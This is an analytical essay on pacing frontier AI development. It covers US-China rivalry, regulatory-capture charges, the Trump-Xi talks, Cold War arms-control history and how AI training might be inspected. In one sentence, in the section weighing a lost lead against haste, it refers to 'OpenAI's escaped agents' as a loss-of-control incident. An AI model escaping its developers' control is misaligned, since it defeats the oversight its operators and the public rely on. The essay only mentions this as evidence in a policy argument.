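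Altman said that focusing more on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain public confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale is costly, but companies do it for many reasons.

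Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It might have waited to avoid alarming investors, or it might have decided late, since Amodei described the decision as recent. If its main aim had been to look responsible, the weeks before the share sale would have been a better time to announce the delay.

### A changed view of the competition

Several leaders did describe the competition differently in September. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that the industry might have to wrestle with a "reframing of what we consider successful". He suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by their punctuality and the time since their last crash.

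But some developers still use the old description alongside the new one. Amodei still calls the competition a race, and in November he again rejected a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Altman and Brockman still defend commercial competition. They seem to have changed their minds more about the danger than about what a company gains by being ahead.

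The September endorsements could still have changed what the companies expected of one another. Four leaders publicly said on the same day that they wanted a slower pace, and each could see the others do so. In an assurance game, this could make a developer expect more caution from its rivals, enough to change its own choice.

Anthropic's conduct gives this idea some support. In February the company dropped its promise to pause alone, but in November it delayed a training run though no rival had promised to do the same. It may have come to expect more caution from the others. But it may also have thought the danger had grown, or that its lead was large enough to allow a six-week delay. Only its internal discussions could show which of these mattered most. The delay would be hardest to maintain if a rival released a clearly better model before January, which has not happened yet.

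### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to regulate it in the industry's own interest. On the night of September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also suggested it might be an "election-season psyop".

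The companies replied that they were willing to act first. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years, even when people accused it of regulatory capture. In November Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary measures showed that it believed in the rules it was proposing for everyone. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" too, although by then Anthropic had done roughly what he had dared it to, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

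His suspicion has some basis. Anthropic could afford mandatory tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small newcomer could, and losing a few days of progress would be a small sacrifice for rules that kept newcomers out. But other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company trying to protect its position. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so it would slow the leader first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company trying to limit regulation would usually prefer a single federal standard that overrides the states.

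Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, raised a different doubt, pointing to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. If Congress takes up a bill like the one Amodei describes, the companies' lobbying records will show whether they are trying to pass it or weaken it.

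## Does rivalry with China undo cooperation among companies?

The White House opposed September's calls for a slower pace mainly because of China. Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to stay ahead, according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

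Their argument depends on China being close behind, China not slowing down, and the loss of the lead being worse than the risks of rushing. If so, American companies that agree to slow down would only give the lead to China, which isn't bound by their agreement. The argument doesn't count against cooperation that doesn't slow companies down, such as warning each other about jailbreaks. Rivalry with China has even encouraged some cooperation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese companies that copy their models.

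### How close is China?

Chinese developers released several strong models in the summer of 2026. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 briefly ranked first in one index of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the American lead in research and development is a few months.

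The lead in chips is much larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent computing power in foreign data centres and train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which is called distillation.

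Copying makes a gap of a few months hard to interpret. A company that depends on copying may stay just behind the leader however fast the leader moves, but it can't overtake by copying alone. The essay *America First* points out that some people fear being overtaken by China while claiming that Chinese progress depends on American models. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to draw on.

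Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. Reuters reported in November that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. China is close behind, but that doesn't show it could take the lead if American companies slowed down for a few months.

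### Would China slow down too?

China initially rejected Amodei's proposal, which its foreign ministry called "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. They think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

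China's government may also have a goal other than AGI. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American rivals.

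This makes a secret national sprint unlikely, at least as of May, but it doesn't show that China would hold back if AGI came within reach. Persuading a government to limit AI might even be harder if it thinks of AI as something like electricity rather than as a weapon.

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments through a Chinese industry association to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about them. Zhipu also signed the Seoul promise to stop if it could not control a model's risks, but it never published the framework that promise required. Open-weight releases limit what such promises can achieve, because a developer can't withdraw a model or add safeguards to it once other people have copies. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have paused training for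 safety reasons.

### Is losing the lead worse than haste?

There is a serious case that the rivalry is real. In a May policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they, not authoritarian governments, shape the rules for it. Amodei described the danger more specifically in September, in passages quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

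Some critics of the race narrative accept part of this. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns that describing AI as a winner-takes-all contest would push China to speed up, but agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues.

Bauschard objects that nobody has explained what leading in AI means. A country might lead on some capabilities and not others, or for only a few months, and a slightly better model doesn't make up for weaker factories, energy supplies or alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to decide wars, because the abilities that would make a lead valuable would also make an accident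 more dangerous.

Amodei's argument also assumes that a Chinese leader in AI would be less careful than an American one. Shultz says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and doubts that American companies are preventing that loss of control. OpenAI's escaped agents support Shultz's doubt, but the lack of known pauses in China gives Amodei's assumption some support.

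A country can also lose its lead by rushing. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. American labs are not on course to protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so a rival might erase their lead overnight. Time spent on security could therefore be more useful than a slightly larger lead.

### How companies used the China argument in Washington

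If race language has changed policy, then how people describe AI matters, whatever one thinks of the race. Transformer investigated how American companies used this language. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of the race narrative. But the article also criticizes some research groups that Transformer's main funder has funded, saying they helped to spread the narrative.

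| Decision | Who made the China argument | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 | Palantir and Scale AI, which won large contracts | The defence secretary was already warning about China in 2019 |
| The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 | A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Officials had their own fears about China's military |
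| California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 | A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The governor objected that the bill focused on the largest models |
| The 2025 AI Action Plan favoured light regulation and faster building of data centres | OpenAI, whose submission mentioned China more than 30 times | Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office |

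The link is clearest for the chip controls. The commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and some of the people who shaped the policy moved between the commission, research groups and the White House. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a general concern about misuse of AI narrowing to a focus on China in 2021 and 2022. But researchers and officials seem to have done more than AI companies to bring about the controls, which reduced Nvidia's sales.

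The same race narrative later helped justify looser controls. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world ran on its technology, and Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, and Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

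Describing AI as a race made beating China the test that every policy had to pass, but it didn't determine which policy won. Companies argued that their own preferences passed the test. Samm Sacks of New America, a critic of the race narrative, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is an exaggeration. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

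Talk of national security can also hurt the companies that use it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the ban ended on June 30. The Internet Governance Project argues that the race narrative encourages this kind of control by connecting digital technology with national security.

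The race narrative has therefore plausibly affected policy, but it had powerful backers. Companies and investors who stood to gain from it repeated it for years, and a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million. A description of AI as a shared danger would probably need backers with a similar stake in it to affect policy.

### How long could American companies slow down?

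In September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that until China joined, any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies had over China.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but America's lead over China is only a few months. That helps explain why he also wants stricter chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures lengthened the lead, American companies would have more time to spend on safety.

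Parrack thinks American labs already have more time than the gap between models suggests. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the American lab is six months ahead and stops for three, its lead falls to three months. Once it restarts, it gains 0.9 months on its rival each month, so it recovers its original lead in a little over three months. It could also keep its lead steady while using less than a third of its computing power for research.

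These figures depend on the two labs' models being equally useful for research, neither lab stealing from the other, and China not concentrating its chips in one project. China could concentrate them if it felt threatened, which would shrink the American lab's advantage.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

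The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. A modest lead and a large advantage in chips might provide most of the time needed if the work takes a year, but not if it takes ten. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, China might also use the pause to catch up, a risk that Amodei's plan is meant to avoid. Parrack's estimate suggests that America could recover from a short pause, but recovery would become less likely the longer the talks lasted.

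Any agreement would also need verification. Anthropic has written that a meaningful slowdown would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Leicht and Singer say it is not yet clear which checks are technically possible.

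### Why Chinese critics called pacing a Cold War tactic

In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Two days later, the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it further proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI".

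*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises the objections of three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security.

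A state newspaper chose these experts, so their comments are better evidence of Beijing's position than of what Chinese developers think in private. But the Internet Governance Project, an American group, makes much the same criticism. It can hardly imagine a more incoherent policy than seeking global cooperation while denying China chips and accusing Chinese companies of theft.

The policy is more coherent than it looks. Rivals can limit one danger together while competing over everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Chip controls also make it safer for American companies to slow down, because China would find it harder to overtake them. But the controls make an agreement less attractive to China.

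The assurance game shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier example, joint caution was worth 4 to each side, and each would be cautious if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to be cautious too. Suppose the chip controls would stay in place under an agreement, lowering the value of joint caution to China from 4 to 3.5. China would then need to be 80% confident of American caution. If the value fell to 3, China would have to be certain. The United States could reverse this effect by offering chips in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to maintain export controls while pursuing coordination.

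Accusations of copying are a separate obstacle to cooperation. On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. They included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose cooperation any slowdown in China would probably need. People at those companies had little reason to treat an American call for shared caution that same week as a friendly offer, though distillation may well threaten the American lead.

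### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both agreements. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

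The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", which suggests a more modest aim.

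The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

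Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging while their disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. A new American rule took effect the day they met, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

No developer is publicly known to have changed its conduct because of these talks. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting, but gave security and alignment as its reasons. Amodei praised the incident channel only in a footnote. None of the announced agreements limits what a company may train or requires it to report an accident to the other country.

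The dialogue could still become useful to developers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying that they are followed. If American companies could check what Chinese labs were doing, their lead would no longer have to limit how much they slowed down.

The new chip rule may affect the Chinese developer Moonshot sooner. Unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times say the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

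## What ended arms races between states?

Five cases from twentieth-century arms races show what happened when people's beliefs about a race changed. In two of them, new information disproved the fear that had driven the race, but building continued. In two others, governments offered or signed cooperative agreements that did not stop Soviet weapons programs. Only the fifth, the INF Treaty of 1987, led both sides to destroy weapons under mutual inspection, and scholars still disagree about whether new ideas or a failing Soviet economy made it possible.

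### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many physicists who had fled the Nazis later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build one, because they feared Hitler would have a bomb first. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany kept only a small research programme.

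In November 1944, an Allied scientific intelligence team examined papers captured in Strasbourg and learned how far behind Germany was in developing an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left around the end of that year because he had joined to counter the threat of a German bomb, and that threat had disappeared. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

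By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, the government had spent most of the roughly $2 billion the project cost, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

Fear of a German bomb therefore helped start the work, but the work continued after that fear was gone. Something similar could happen in AI. If American developers learned that China was much further behind than they had thought, they would still be competing with each other and would still have customers.

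### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

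Photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, intelligence analysts thought the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The Kennedy administration announced the following month that the United States was well ahead.

Kennedy had ordered more missiles early in 1961, and he continued the expansion after the evidence came in. The American force grew from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967. Better information may have kept it from growing larger, since some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand. But pressure in Congress made it hard for Kennedy to order many fewer. Soviet leaders, whose bluff had failed, built more than 1,000 missiles of their own by the end of the decade.

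In 1961 the satellite photographs corrected a false belief, but there was no agreement for them to verify. Satellites later helped limit the race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare failed talks on freezing missile numbers in 1964 with the SALT I talks, which produced limits in 1972. They attribute the difference to improved satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

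### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy. The authority would own or manage the mines and factories that could supply a bomb programme, and would inspect other sites. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no government could veto.

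Baruch presented the bomb as a danger to everyone and told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory to inspectors while America still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls, so America would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

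Neither side stopped work during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. A UN commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council. They tested their first bomb in August 1949.

Trust might not have been enough to save the plan. Even if America had kept its word, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists had yet to learn how. Stalin may have preferred to race whatever America did, as the weaker developer does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

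### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The preamble describes this as "for the sake of all mankind". But the convention provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

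President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. His advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States was giving up something it did not value much. They also thought that American research might help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one institute defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence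 in 1992.

The Soviets may have seen a chance to gain an advantage while their rival held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But some people who worked in the programme later said they had believed America was cheating too. Inspections could have helped in either case, by making it harder for the Soviets to cheat and by showing them that America was not cheating.

Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not detect cheating and could expose secrets about its defences and its drug companies.

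### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the more accurate SS-20. The United States responded by placing new missiles in Europe in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on limiting such weapons. On December 8, 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which committed both countries to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

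The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of June 1, 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones.

The treaty covered missiles but let each side keep the nuclear material in the missiles' warheads. A Reagan administration official told the Senate that checking the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

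There were five types of inspection.

| Inspection | What inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the numbers each side had declared at the start |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity |
| Short-notice | Visited declared sites up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for five more |
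| Continuous | Monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country for up to 13 years |

Inspectors could not go wherever they liked. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that many of the missiles were in other countries, whose governments had to consent to inspections. A joint commission settled the practical details. It met 26 times in 13 years and made 16 amendments to its inspection procedures, according to the U.S. Department of State.

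Each side's right to inspect the other ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified, but the ban on missiles had no end date. In July 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The Trump administration also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned type. In August 2025, Russia said it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

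### The case that ideas changed Soviet policy

In February 1986, Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers "can only be mutual". This idea, part of what he called "new thinking", was unusual language for a Soviet leader. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen traced the idea partly to Western Europe, where peace researchers and Social Democratic politicians had developed a doctrine called common security. They argued that no country could be safe from a nuclear-armed opponent unless the opponent felt safe too.

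The doctrine of common security reached Moscow through members of an international commission on security, which the Swedish Social Democrat Olof Palme chaired in the early 1980s. One member, the West German politician Egon Bahr, introduced the doctrine to the group, which included Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Soviet foreign policy institute. Arbatov later advised Gorbachev, who said his own views on disarmament were close or identical to those of Social Democrats such as Bahr.

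Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes a similar case for the scientists and doctors who kept in touch across the Iron Curtain. Von Hippel and his co-authors, who were among them, describe the role of Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became his close adviser. In May 1986, Velikhov agreed with an American environmental group to set up earthquake detectors near both countries' nuclear test sites. American scientists arrived in Kazakhstan that July, 17 months before the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders had long feared that foreign inspectors would be spies, so admitting the Americans was a significant change.

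Soviet scientists studied Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space and recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. This advice may have made the INF Treaty easier to reach, because in 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the American project as a condition for removing missiles from Europe.

The best evidence for the importance of ideas is that leaders facing similar economic problems responded differently. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before Gorbachev, faced problems much like his, but under them Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks and the country sped up its production of nuclear weapons. China's leaders also had a weak economy to repair, and they reformed it without loosening their political control.

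However, the similarity between Gorbachev's language and the Social Democrats' doesn't prove they changed his mind. He wanted their support, so he had good reason to sound like them. Von Hippel and his co-authors are also describing their own influence, which participants may easily overestimate.

The same contacts had achieved very little under earlier Soviet leaders. Risse-Kappen attributes this to the centralisation of Soviet power, which meant that an idea had to reach someone at the top who wanted to hear it. Once it did, policy could change quickly. In the United States, scientists found it easier to get a hearing but harder to build lasting support.

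Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and continued the halt through 1986, but Reagan did not join him. The House of Representatives voted for limits on American tests in August 1986, after the Soviets had agreed to monitoring stations. The Senate took another six years to pass a halt. Gorbachev's halt required a sacrifice and outsiders could check it, but that was not enough to change American policy while it lasted.

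### The case that economic decline drove the change

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that the new ideas were largely a response to economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, even though it was already much larger.

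Military spending made this harder to bear. It took up 15–20% of the Soviet economy in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. The Soviets were also falling behind in technologies that would matter for future weapons. In 1987 they made 51,000 personal computers, while American companies made more than 8.6 million. Western companies were increasingly sharing research and spreading production across countries, but the Soviet Union could not do the same while it remained isolated.

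Records of private discussions show that these problems worried Soviet leaders. On October 4, 1986, a week before he met Reagan in Iceland, Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the Soviet Union could not afford another round of the arms race. He said, "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Two of the more conservative members, Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, argued for greater concessions on INF missiles.

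Brooks and Wohlforth's most interesting evidence comes from officials who did not share Gorbachev's outlook. If new ideas were the main cause of the change in Soviet policy, these officials should have fought it, but many accepted it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet armed forces, told the American secretary of state in December 1987 that his country was in trouble and added, "That is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF". Dmitry Yazov, a defence minister who later joined a coup against Gorbachev, also said that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose so many prosperous countries.

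Some of this testimony dates from after the Soviet collapse, when memories could have changed. But many hard-liners who wanted to blame Gorbachev for the collapse admitted that the country could not have kept competing. They had a reason to claim the opposite, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible.

The timing fits less well. Brooks and Wohlforth say the new policy came so long after the slowdown of the 1970s because leaders need several years to recognise a trend. Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that they date the leadership's serious concern about decline to the early 1980s. But Gorbachev began by increasing military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. Brooks and Wohlforth say his foreign policy became truly radical only in 1988, when his economic reforms were clearly failing, but he had already signed the INF Treaty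 by then.

### How the two explanations fit together

Economic decline explains why even conservatives accepted that the Soviet Union had to retreat, but it explains the terms of the INF Treaty less well. Hard-liners who accepted the need for cuts still opposed particular concessions, such as including the Oka, a short-range missile. Another leader facing the same budget might have offered a smaller deal or kept inspectors out. Destroying missiles already built probably saved little money, so the treaty's main economic value was that it might reduce tension and slow the next round of spending.

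Brooks and Wohlforth's main claim concerns the overall Soviet retreat, and they say ideas may turn out to be very important in explaining more detailed decisions. Risse-Kappen accepts that economic trouble created a demand for new policies. The remaining dispute is over how many options that trouble left open. The contrast between Gorbachev and his predecessors suggests there were several, at least until 1988.

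In the Soviet Union, the cost of racing rose before a leader open to new ideas came to power. That order is discouraging for anyone hoping to change how AI developers behave, because frontier developers today are in almost the opposite position. Their revenue is growing, and investors are eager to fund the next model. Describing the competition differently would be more likely to change what developers do after an accident or a financial loss had already made racing look too dangerous or too expensive.

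### Why arms control is rare

Rivals often miss out on agreements that would benefit both. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, and they argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is close enough to catch cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

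Their model shows how close the monitoring has to be. Suppose a state is tempted to build a banned weapon in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success would bring a gain of G. The other state offers a reward, S, for keeping the agreement. The cheat loses this reward if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. Leaving out the small discount for later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

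[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

In an example with invented numbers, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. Monitoring then needs to catch about 22% of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 62.5% if the chance is 20%. If any inspections able to catch more than half of failed attempts would expose too many secrets, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. A weapon that a state can build quickly is therefore much harder to control.

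Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could monitor them. But factories could switch from making civilian planes to making bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections partly because it feared they would reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few weapons it had.

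Saddam Hussein had a more personal reason to resist inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff might have learned how to get past his bodyguards. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

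The INF negotiations show that the problem can be solved. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. In the second round of talks, they proposed continuous monitoring at just one Soviet plant. A sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

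Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less risky. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections would embarrass the military without weakening the country. This is one of the clearest cases of a changed belief making an agreement possible, but the belief was about how much harm inspections would do, not whether the two countries were in a race.

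### What this means for inspecting AI training

Coe and Vaynman's article is about weapons, but AI raises the same problem. Like battleships, the largest data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. They use enormous amounts of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. With little help from the country that owned them, other governments could therefore check whether it was keeping to a limit on the number of large data centres.

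Checking what the chips are used for is more like monitoring aircraft factories. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or do scientific calculations, and satellite images can't show which. An inspector would probably need access to the computers or their records, and the same computers may also hold the model's weights, the company's training methods and its customers' data.

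Inspections are also riskier for AI than they were for missiles. A Soviet inspector could have learned an American missile's weaknesses, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. A government might therefore refuse inspections that it would accept for a weapon of similar importance.

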